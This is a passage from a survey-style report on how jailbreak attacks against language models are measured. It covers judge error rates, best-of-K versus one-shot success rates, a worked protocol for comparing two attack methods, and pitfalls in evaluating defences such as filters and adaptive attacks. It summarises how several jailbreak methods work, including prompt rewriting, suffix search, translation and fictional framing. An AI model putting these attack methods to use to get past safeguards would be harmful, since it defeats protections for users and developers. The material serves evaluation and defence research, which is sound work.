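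Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, break a reply into ordered steps and check whether each is correct. This lowered the false positive rate by 14.9 percentage points on a test set of replies that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. It also reclassified many attacks as failures that earlier judges had counted as successes.

### The same attacks under three judges

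In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests. They compared three judges, which were phrase matching, a trained classifier and the language model Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B followed the StrongREJECT rubric, and scores above 0.5 were counted as successes. The table gives the success rates of four of the jailbreak methods over all 150 combinations of request and model.

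| Method | Phrase matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under phrase matching but last under the rubric judge, while persuasion rose from seventh to first. Differences in strictness can't explain these changes, because the classifier gave translation a much higher success rate than the rubric judge did but found no successes among the fictional scenarios.

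Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. They may apply different definitions of success, or apply the same definition and make different mistakes. To find out, someone has to read the replies. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final replies to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is a failure under any criterion that requires an answer. The study has no similar check for the fictional scenarios, so the classifier may have missed real successes there, or the rubric judge may have recorded false ones.

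The rubric judge's ranking is also uncertain. Nobody had validated Qwen3-30B as a rubric judge, and the same model wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. When a method produced several replies to a request, the classifier scored only one, chosen by a separate model, while the other two judges considered them all. Some of the gap may come from that selection.

### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

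Judges that only look for refusals can overstate an attack's success, because a model that doesn't refuse may still answer badly. Souly and colleagues began to suspect this when they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic and found that GPT-4's replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

They then tested 37 jailbreak methods in two settings where refusals played little part. In one, they sent the jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so a lower score had to come from a worse answer. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions altered with the same methods. In both settings, the methods that were best at getting past refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

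The Dolphin test still relied on a judge to score the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J)/B,

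where B is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. If a model originally gets 90% right and a jailbroken version gets 45% right, the tax is 50%. Questions that the model still refuses don't count towards J, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack gets past refusals.

The tax varied widely between methods that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example exchanges, reduced accuracy only slightly. Methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though Nikolić and colleagues told PAIR to leave the question unchanged. Because some methods recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, the refusal training can't have destroyed the models' knowledge.

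Models might treat an artificial ban on mathematics differently from a real safeguard. To test this, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded arithmetic problems to mention topics such as bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them without special training. Because odd wording could itself cause mistakes, they made a second version that mentioned harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

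School mathematics is still an imperfect substitute for harmful tasks, because one mistake ruins a calculation but may leave a plan useful. Nikolić and colleagues also cite AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of multi-step tasks on which jailbroken models lost little ability, although it tested only one jailbreak method. The evidence supports checking the quality of answers for each method, but not reducing every reported success rate by a fixed amount.

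### How a judge's errors change the success rate

We can calculate how much a judge distorts a success rate if we know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Let a be the true success rate according to the success criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Real successes make up a fraction a of all replies, so correct flags contribute TPR × a to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a, so mistaken flags contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

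expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, the true success rate is 50% for both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
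| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. Someone who knew only that the judge's accuracy was 80% on both would wrongly conclude that B is less safe.

If the error rates are known, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

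For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. But the error rates have to come from the system being tested. Correcting B's result with A's error rates would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If people label 100 failed replies from system A to estimate its false positive rate of 16%, the estimate could be off by about 7 percentage points either way, and that error alone would move the corrected success rate by about 6 points. The denominator approaches zero as the rates at which the judge flags successes and failures get closer together. If the two rates are equal, the judge's results give no information about a and can't be corrected.

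False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 2% of replies are real successes and a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, it reports a success rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. False positives also accumulate when an experimenter draws many replies to each request and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed replies, independently each time, would record a success on 39.5% of requests if each received 50 failed replies. The correction above therefore applies to one-shot rates. Correcting a best-of-K rate requires error rates measured on whole sets of K replies.

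Judges sometimes make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attack methods. Attacks that add gibberish to a prompt may more often produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones, which would raise their measured success rates even if they got no more help from the model.

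### How accurate are judges in practice?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five judges that need one. JADES, which splits a request into weighted subquestions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Two judges that ask a language model for a single overall verdict did worse, which suggests that dividing the judgment into parts helps.

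High accuracy can be misleading when most replies are failures. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set were successes, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would be right 78% of the time. One of the single-verdict judges reached 85.5%, but more than a third of the replies it labeled successes were failures.

A judge's developers may also choose test replies that suit their own idea of success. In *JailMeter* (2026), a judge that extracts the relevant evidence before deciding correctly classified 97.3% of its developers' own test set, which was also Mu's second set. Its accuracy on that set was lower in Mu's comparison, where JADES did better, although a different underlying language model may explain some of the drop. JADES has a similar advantage on the first set, which its own developers created, so its lead on the second set is better evidence of its accuracy.

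Changing only the style of a reply can change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People gave the rewritten replies almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But the HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Two other judges also missed more. A jailbreak that asks for fiction could therefore look less effective than it is. When Eiras and colleagues added text designed to mislead the judges, one judge missed every harmful reply.

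*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. A small trained version of StrongREJECT had flagged 6,642 replies from four models under several attacks as harmful, but human labelers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges were then tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

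The same classifier was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set. The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. The first set includes refusals, which are easy to recognise, whereas another judge had already labelled all the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* as harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases, and accuracy over a whole experiment would be higher. Still, an attack success rate counts only flagged replies, so errors among them affect it directly.

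To correct for these errors, the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after this correction. This attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. For a one-shot rate, the result is TPR × a, which equals the true rate a only if the judge misses no successes. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the result would be 38% for system A and 45% for system B, so the two would still look different.

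Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still consistently wrong. When Ran and colleagues let five judges vote, the result was slightly worse than the best single judge's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes keeping only the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. But this changes what the success rate measures, because it then covers only harms that are easy to judge.

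Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak method. This requires people to label a sample of replies from every combination of system and method the study compares. The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag, since otherwise nobody can tell how many successful attacks the judge missed.

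## When can the success rates of two jailbreak methods be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare jailbreak methods using success rates that measure different things, and that even a perfect judge wouldn't prevent this. Similarly, if 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the standard drug survive for three, the new drug may be no better, even though both figures are correct.

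They want researchers to begin with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criterion, such as the bookshop's rule about revealing the murderer.
- A distribution of requests, which describes what attackers might ask for and how often. The tester could give every novel in stock the same weight, or give more weight to the bestsellers.
- The conditions, which cover the attacker's access, knowledge and resources, and the settings of the model.

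The researcher also has to choose between a one-shot and a best-of-K rate. Let θ be the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds, and let E stand for the average over the distribution of requests. If the attempts are independent, the two estimands are

one-shot: E[θ]

best-of-K: E[1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ].

Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands would support the claim the researcher wants to make. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its estimand. The second condition fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's replies than on the other's, or if the test includes requests that aren't really harmful.

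Using the same procedure for both methods doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, and it isn't always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests but a single definition of toxicity. Their conditions apply only to comparisons, so a researcher can show that a jailbreak exists without meeting them.

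### One reply against 392

The main example is a comparison of two methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Generation Exploitation, which varies text-generation settings such as temperature, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, which automatically searches for suffixes to add to a prompt. The developers of Generation Exploitation concluded that their method was more effective.

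For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. One classifier picked the most promising reply, and another decided whether it was a success. GCG's search ran for 500 steps, but the model then gave only one reply, to the final suffix. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore in effect a best-of-392 success rate, while GCG's 31% is the success rate from a single reply.

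If a single reply to some request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent replies is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two success rates therefore don't show which method is better. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search and counting a success if any of them works.

They also tested whether the settings mattered. With 49 replies per request under each setting, the one-shot rate on the same model stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. Two extreme cases show how this can happen. If half the requests have a θ of 40% and the rest have a θ of zero, the one-shot rate is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is 50%. If every request has a θ of 20%, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. At higher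 temperatures, fewer requests had practically no chance of success, which moved the model towards the second case. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate also rose with temperature, so settings can affect both rates.

### Repeating the plain request

Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak method about 50 attempts per request but tried the unmodified requests only once, and these succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to this model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is hard to interpret. But a method that needs 50 attempts to reach 60% may be no better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

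The experiment shows that a baseline with only one attempt can make a jailbreak look effective when most of its success came from extra attempts. This could happen with any model that samples its replies. The 83% itself isn't evidence about how current models behave, because Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When they sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests once each, all three of their judges gave a success rate of 0%. When they drew 100 replies to each request, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%, the trained classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated a success rate of about 42%, but describes this as an informal, subjective check. Some replies that contained no refusal phrases were incoherent text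 with words from the request.

The classifier comes from the Generation Exploitation study, which also supplied the judge behind the 83%. That figure may therefore be too high as well, especially since a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce more incoherent text. Even so, the rubric judge's 50% is higher than the 30% it gave the best of the eight jailbreak methods on this model. That method had only one attempt per request, so this comparison is also unequal and favours the plain requests.

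### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

A method that succeeds more often than another with one attempt per request can succeed less often when both are given many attempts. Suppose method A always works on 40% of requests and never on the others, while method B has a 10% chance of working on each attempt at any request. With one attempt, A leads by 40% to 10%. With five attempts they are about level, because B's success rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 attempts, B reaches 88% and A is still at 40%.

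Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 requests from HarmBench. With one attempt per request, a method that randomly alters letters had a lower success rate than a model trained to write suffixes. With 15 attempts, its rate was already higher, and with 1,000 it was 93%, compared with 75% for the suffix-writing model.

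Since 1,000 attempts per request are expensive, Feng and colleagues worked out how to predict the result from fewer. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large K, it follows that

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − c · K^(−α),

where c and α are constants estimated from the data. The size of α depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero, because these are the ones that still fail after many attempts. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of requests that still fail. A method that succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts would then succeed on about 80% within 1,000.

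Feng and colleagues tested this on three methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which uses each request's observed success rate as θ in 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ, was off by 12 points. It treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that will never succeed.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't suit a search that learns from its earlier failures. Its constants apply only to the requests, model, method and judge that produced them. The formula predicts what the judge will record, which could include many false positives after 1,000 attempts. It is most useful for estimating whether the ranking of two methods is likely to change with more attempts than the tester can run.

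In Nguyen and colleagues' study, changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, a method that places requests in fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one attempt. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed the fictional method five replies and the rewriting method a single search of up to five rounds, the fictional method rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%.

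Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed two things at once for the rewriting method, cutting its starting points from five to one and taking away most of its replies. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a single search may get stuck where one of five would have succeeded. The experiment can't show how much of the reversal is due to each change. They also ran it only once, on 50 requests, and don't claim statistical significance. It is still good evidence that neither ranking describes the methods in general.

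### Counting only reliable successes

A best-of-K rate suits an attacker who needs one good reply, but someone who wants a prompt that works every time would need a different measure. If a prompt works 90% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose counting a jailbreak only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the three attack types they compared stayed the same. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from inconsistent verdicts by the judge and is little evidence of how reliably the prompts worked.

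Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rankings can be trusted whatever the value of k. This doesn't contradict the results of Feng and colleagues, because requiring more verdicts is different from allowing the attacker more attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten requests, which is too few to establish that a ranking is stable.

### What each attacker could see and adjust

Comparing the success rate of a direct attack with that of a transferred attack doesn't show which method is better, even if the number of attempts is the same. In a direct attack, the attacker develops the prompts on the target model, while in a transferred attack they develop them on another model and then try them on the target. A low rate for a transferred attack may therefore mean only that the two models differ. If the same method is used both ways, the comparison could show how much an attacker gains from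 access to the target.

Testing a method on the same requests used to develop it can also inflate its success rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompt templates on 50 requests and reports only the best result. If every template really works half the time and the results are independent, the best one will score about 63% on average by luck. The tester can remove this advantage by choosing the template on one set of requests and measuring its success on another.

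The term "Top-1" can refer to two different success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use it for a rate that counts a request as a success if any variant succeeds. The developers of GPTFuzzer, a program that generates templates, use it for the rate of the single best template. Suppose three templates each get a model to reveal the endings of 20 out of 50 novels, and the model reveals 40 of the endings under at least one template. The Top-1 rate would be 80% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

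In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much one method's success rate on one model can vary with the method's settings. They ran nine versions of PAIR against Mistral-7B, combining three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average over all nine was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one version succeeded. For a method that encodes requests, the best of 36 versions reached 81% on the same model, while the average was 16%.

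New methods often look better than older ones partly because their developers tune the new method but run the older one in only a single version. A new method that scored 60% on these requests would beat the average version of PAIR but lose to the best. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best rate, the average and the share of requests on which any version succeeds. The average is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how many poor versions the tester included, and an attacker wouldn't pick a version at random. The 88% combines the results of nine attempts, so to find out how much variety helps, a tester would have to compare it with nine attempts using the best version alone.

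### Counting computation

Two methods can also use very different amounts of computation to get the same number of replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that, at GCG's usual settings, generating the reply that is scored takes less than 0.01% of the method's computation. Nearly all the rest goes into searching for a prompt beforehand. If GCG and a method without any search were each given 392 replies, GCG would therefore still use far more computation. Methods that use a second model to write prompts also need computation for that model, which a count of replies leaves out. Beyer and colleagues also found that rankings of models by safety can change when testers draw several replies instead of one.

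Boreiko and colleagues compared five methods more closely by adapting them all to the same limit on unusual text and testing them on the same 300 requests, with the same judge and system prompt. They also counted each method's computation. One method normally stops after a minute, which makes it stronger on a faster computer. They replaced this time limit with a rule that allowed more computation. Average success rates were 13% for PAIR, 24% for GCG and 82% for the strongest method, a random search for suffixes. The suffix searches, including GCG, did better than PAIR even though the limit favours fluent prompts like PAIR's.

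The five methods still had unequal budgets, because most kept their original stopping rules. Boreiko and colleagues also mostly used HarmBench's standard settings, and Maple and colleagues' results suggest that other settings could change PAIR's success rate considerably. But Boreiko and colleagues plotted success against computation, which at least lets readers compare the methods at an amount of computation that all of them reached.

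### Differences due to chance

A rate measured on 50 requests is also imprecise. If the requests are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a measured rate a on n requests is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

A success rate of 50% on 50 requests has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. If two such rates are measured on separate sets of requests, the margin for their difference is about 20 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, and drawing more replies to the same 50 can't replace them. The margin also doesn't account for hand-picked requests, which may differ from the requests of interest in ways that a larger sample doesn't correct.

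Using the same requests for both methods usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one method succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and the other on 22. If each method was tested on a separate set of requests, equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Now suppose both methods were tested on the same requests, and both succeeded on 20, only the first on 10, and only the second on 2. Equally good methods would split those 12 requests at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. This calculation requires the result for each request, which a published percentage doesn't contain.

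Many methods also make random choices, so a second run can give a different rate on the same requests. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. For most attacks the rates differed by up to 20 percentage points, and in one case by 50. They used only ten requests, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, and a larger test would probably show less variation. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

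### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose the tester from the bookshop wants to compare two invented methods. Costume puts the question about the murderer into a short story. Ladder has a second model revise the question after each failure. An advertisement for Ladder claims that it succeeds on 66% of novels and Costume on only 30%. But the 66% allows 20 messages per novel and the 30% allows one. The tester could make a fairer comparison as follows:

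1. **State the claim.** She wants to know which method reveals more endings to a customer who may send up to 20 messages about each novel. A novel counts if at least one reply would tell a reader who the murderer is.
2. **Draw the requests.** She picks 250 novels at random from the stock, sets 50 aside for tuning and uses the other 200 to test both methods.
3. **Fix the conditions.** Both methods face the same version of the assistant, with the same system prompt, filters and temperature. Both may read its replies but not its parameters, and both may practise on it directly.
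4. **Tune both methods.** Each gets the same number of trial messages on the 50 tuning novels. She then fixes the settings and doesn't change them during the test.
5. **Count every message.** A message that Ladder sends during its search uses up one of the 20, even if only the last reply looks promising. She also records the calls to Ladder's second model.
6. **Add a matched baseline.** She sends the plain question 20 times for each novel, under the same conditions.
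7. **Check the judge.** The judge that decides the result must not be the one that guides Ladder's search. People who don't know which method produced the replies label a sample from each method and the baseline, including complete sets of 20 replies and sets in which the judge found no success.
8. **Repeat the test and save the results.** She runs everything with three different seeds and keeps the verdict on every reply, so that others can calculate rates she didn't report.

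In the first run, comparison with the human labels shows no mistakes by the judge. The other two runs are similar.

| Messages allowed | Plain question | Costume | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% | 12% |
| 5 | 14% | 42% | 38% |
| 20 | 35% | 50% | 66% |

With 20 messages each, Ladder leads Costume by 16 points instead of the advertised 36. Ladder alone succeeds on 48 novels and Costume alone on 16, which gives the lead a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With one message, Costume is clearly better. With five, Costume alone succeeds on 30 novels and Ladder alone on 22, too small a difference to show which is better. Asking 20 plain questions reveals the endings of 35% of the novels, and Ladder adds 31 points to that baseline. It would appear to add 62 if compared with a single plain question.

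The claim in the first step assumes a limit on messages, but a customer might care more about money. If each call to Ladder's second model costs as much as a message to the assistant, 20 rounds of Ladder cost about as much as 40 messages with Costume. So the tester also runs Costume with 40 messages and gets 54%, which reduces Ladder's lead to 12 points. She can report that Ladder reveals more endings at either of these limits and that Costume is better for a customer who can send only one message. She can't say which method would do better on another company's assistant.

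## Do studies of defences apply the same standard?

A study of a defence compares a system with and without one safeguard, so everything else in the experiment should stay the same. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes every result by five components: the model, the attack, the defence, the set of requests and the judge. Two results are directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings. The bookshop's tester followed much the same rule when she compared Costume with Ladder. Defence studies raise two further problems: attackers can react to a safeguard, and a safeguard can make the system less useful.

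*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers choose requests, run attacks and judge replies, and adds new experiments. It concludes that noise and bias at each stage can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that blocks any question containing the word "murderer". The tester resends 50 prompts that worked before, all containing that word, and the filter blocks them all. But a customer who asks about "the culprit" still learns the ending. A fairer test would fix the attacker's access and budget, and let the attacker choose new prompts after learning about the filter.

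Hong and colleagues partly applied this standard. Their attacks that search for prompts ran against the defended system and could respond to its refusals, but they used general-purpose attacks and did not redesign them to exploit a particular defence. Xu and colleagues also let attacks respond to the defended system. The strongest defence in their tests was Hidden State Guard, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. On both models, it removed at least 96% of the successes of 11 of 13 attacks. Xu and colleagues add that researchers still need to test defences of this kind against attacks that take the monitoring into account.

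Developers can also fit a defence too closely to one kind of attack. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, which tries to make a model begin its response with a fixed phrase. R2D2 resists other attacks of this kind fairly well, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on such a phrase.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. Most of the original studies had reported rates near zero. A low success rate against attacks that ignore the defence is therefore weak evidence of security. A proof such as the one for erase-and-check avoids this problem, but only for the inputs it covers.

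### When the filter is also the judge

Suppose a model truly complies with 40 of 100 attacks, and a filter catches 80% of the harmful replies. The filter blocks 32 of them and misses 8, so 8% of attacks still succeed. If the experimenter uses the same classifier as the judge, it will label those 8 replies safe, just as it did when it was the filter. Assuming it never flags a harmless reply, the results are:

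| | True result | Result according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the filter | 40% | 32% |
| Success rate with the filter | 8% | 0% |
| Share of successes removed | 80% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues call the last row the defence success rate. It is (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. In this example it would be 100% however bad the classifier was, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the toxicity scorer.

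A separate judge would find some of the 8 missed replies. If it recognises 80% of real successes, whether or not the filter missed them, the measured rate will be 6.4%. But two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss the same replies, which would bring the measured rate closer to zero. People therefore need to read some of the replies that both classifiers passed.

Xu and colleagues' study has a partial overlap of this kind, because it tested LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, as a defence and also used it as the second judge. GPT-4o was the main judge, and people settled disagreements between the two, so no person would have reviewed a harmful reply that both judges missed. The overlap probably mattered less than in the example above, because LlamaGuard screened prompts when it was the defence and replies when it was a judge. The overlap also didn't guarantee LlamaGuard a good score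 as a defence, since it removed none of PAIR's successes on one model.

### How a defence can mislead an independent judge

A defence can change the style of a model's replies, and the judge may then make different mistakes on the defended system. Beyer and colleagues used two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small trained version of StrongREJECT, to score about 5.3 million replies. Attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter model, two of them trained to resist jailbreaks. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

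In Hong and colleagues' study, whether a defence called RPO appeared to help or harm depended on the judge. RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt. According to the main judge, a language model that reads only the reply, RPO raised the average attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points. A search for refusal phrases showed a fall of 2.0 points, and the HarmBench classifier showed no clear change. A safety text may make a model more likely to open with a warning without changing what follows, which would explain the difference between the first two results. Hong and colleagues have not yet compared their judges with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

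Experimenters also have to keep the judge's input the same. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same saved replies, once with the plain request and once with the full jailbreak prompt. It classified 3% to 18% of the replies as successes with the plain request and 83% to 94% with the full prompt, depending on which model had helped write the prompts.

### Counting refused harmless requests

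A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and a defence success rate of 100%. Both rates are measured without harmless requests, so they don't show how many of those the system refuses. Beyer and colleagues found that many defence papers test whether the model can still pass standard exams but not whether it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which tests for such refusals, includes a question about how to stab a balloon. A filter that blocks every prompt containing "stab" would fail that question but do well on an arithmetic exam.

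The harmless requests in an over-refusal test have to be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues criticise another test set for including a request to write a phishing-style e-mail in order to learn the warning signs. Some developers would want their model to refuse this, so a refusal isn't necessarily a mistake. Over-refusal tests also take little compute, because each request needs only one reply and no search for a prompt.

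Attack success alone can be a misleading measure of a defence, as Hong and colleagues' results show. A simple filter that searched replies for forbidden phrases reduced average attack success on six hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of the five defences tested on them. But it also reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, mostly by causing refusals. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy by only 2.8 points, but attack success fell only to 22.8%. The phrase filter was deliberately simple, so the drop in accuracy it caused isn't typical of modern filters.

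A defence can also make a model less useful without causing many more refusals. Another defence reconstructs the user's request from the model's reply. It increased refusals of open-ended tasks on the hosted models by only 2.6 points, but the share of instructions the models followed on one test fell by 60 points. Xu and colleagues' own tests of usefulness covered subjects such as logic, calculus and American football. Most defences lowered scores only slightly on these tests, but the questions contain little that a filter would flag as harmful, so they don't measure over-refusal.

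Many filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting blocks both more attacks and more harmless requests. Suppose defence A lets 5% of attacks succeed and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while defence B lets 12% succeed and refuses 2%. These figures don't show which is better, but the experimenter could make B stricter until it also refuses 20% of harmless requests, then compare the attack success rates. The acceptable refusal rate depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a defence that refuses 2% of harmless requests refuses about 20 of them for every attack it faces.

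### Thirteen attacks and five defences

Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, and tested five defences on two of the models. They also compared automated judges with human labels, though they count four judges in the introduction and describe seven in the appendix. They report that other measures often contradict conclusions drawn from attack success rates alone. For four attacks, their figures include the average success rate over the ten models, the variation between repeated attempts, and the average number of tokens used per request on one model.

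| Attack | Average success rate | Variation (0 is most consistent) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewrites requests and hides them in other tasks) | 66.6% | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker (spreads a request over a conversation) | 61.4% | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive (searches for a prompt using token probabilities) | 57.7% | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker (presents a request as code) | 54.6% | 0.06 | 889 |

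ReNeLLM has the highest success rate but is the least consistent of all 13 attacks. CodeAttacker uses about 500 times fewer tokens than LLM-Adaptive, and its success rate is only three points lower. A developer worried about large-scale attacks that use few tokens might therefore prioritise CodeAttacker over attacks with higher success rates.

The additional measures can mislead too. The variation score is a standard deviation, so an attack that fails every time gets the best possible score, 0. Xu and colleagues also divide each attack's success rate on a new model by its rate on the model used to develop the prompts. DrAttack, which splits requests into parts, has the highest ratio, 2.62, but succeeded on only 11% of requests to the new models.

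The defence results also depended heavily on the model. Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, cut the successes of a persuasion attack by 94% on Llama 3 8B but by only 1% on Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that a single score can hide important differences. However, both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well the same defences would protect current systems.

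### Different attackers, different definitions

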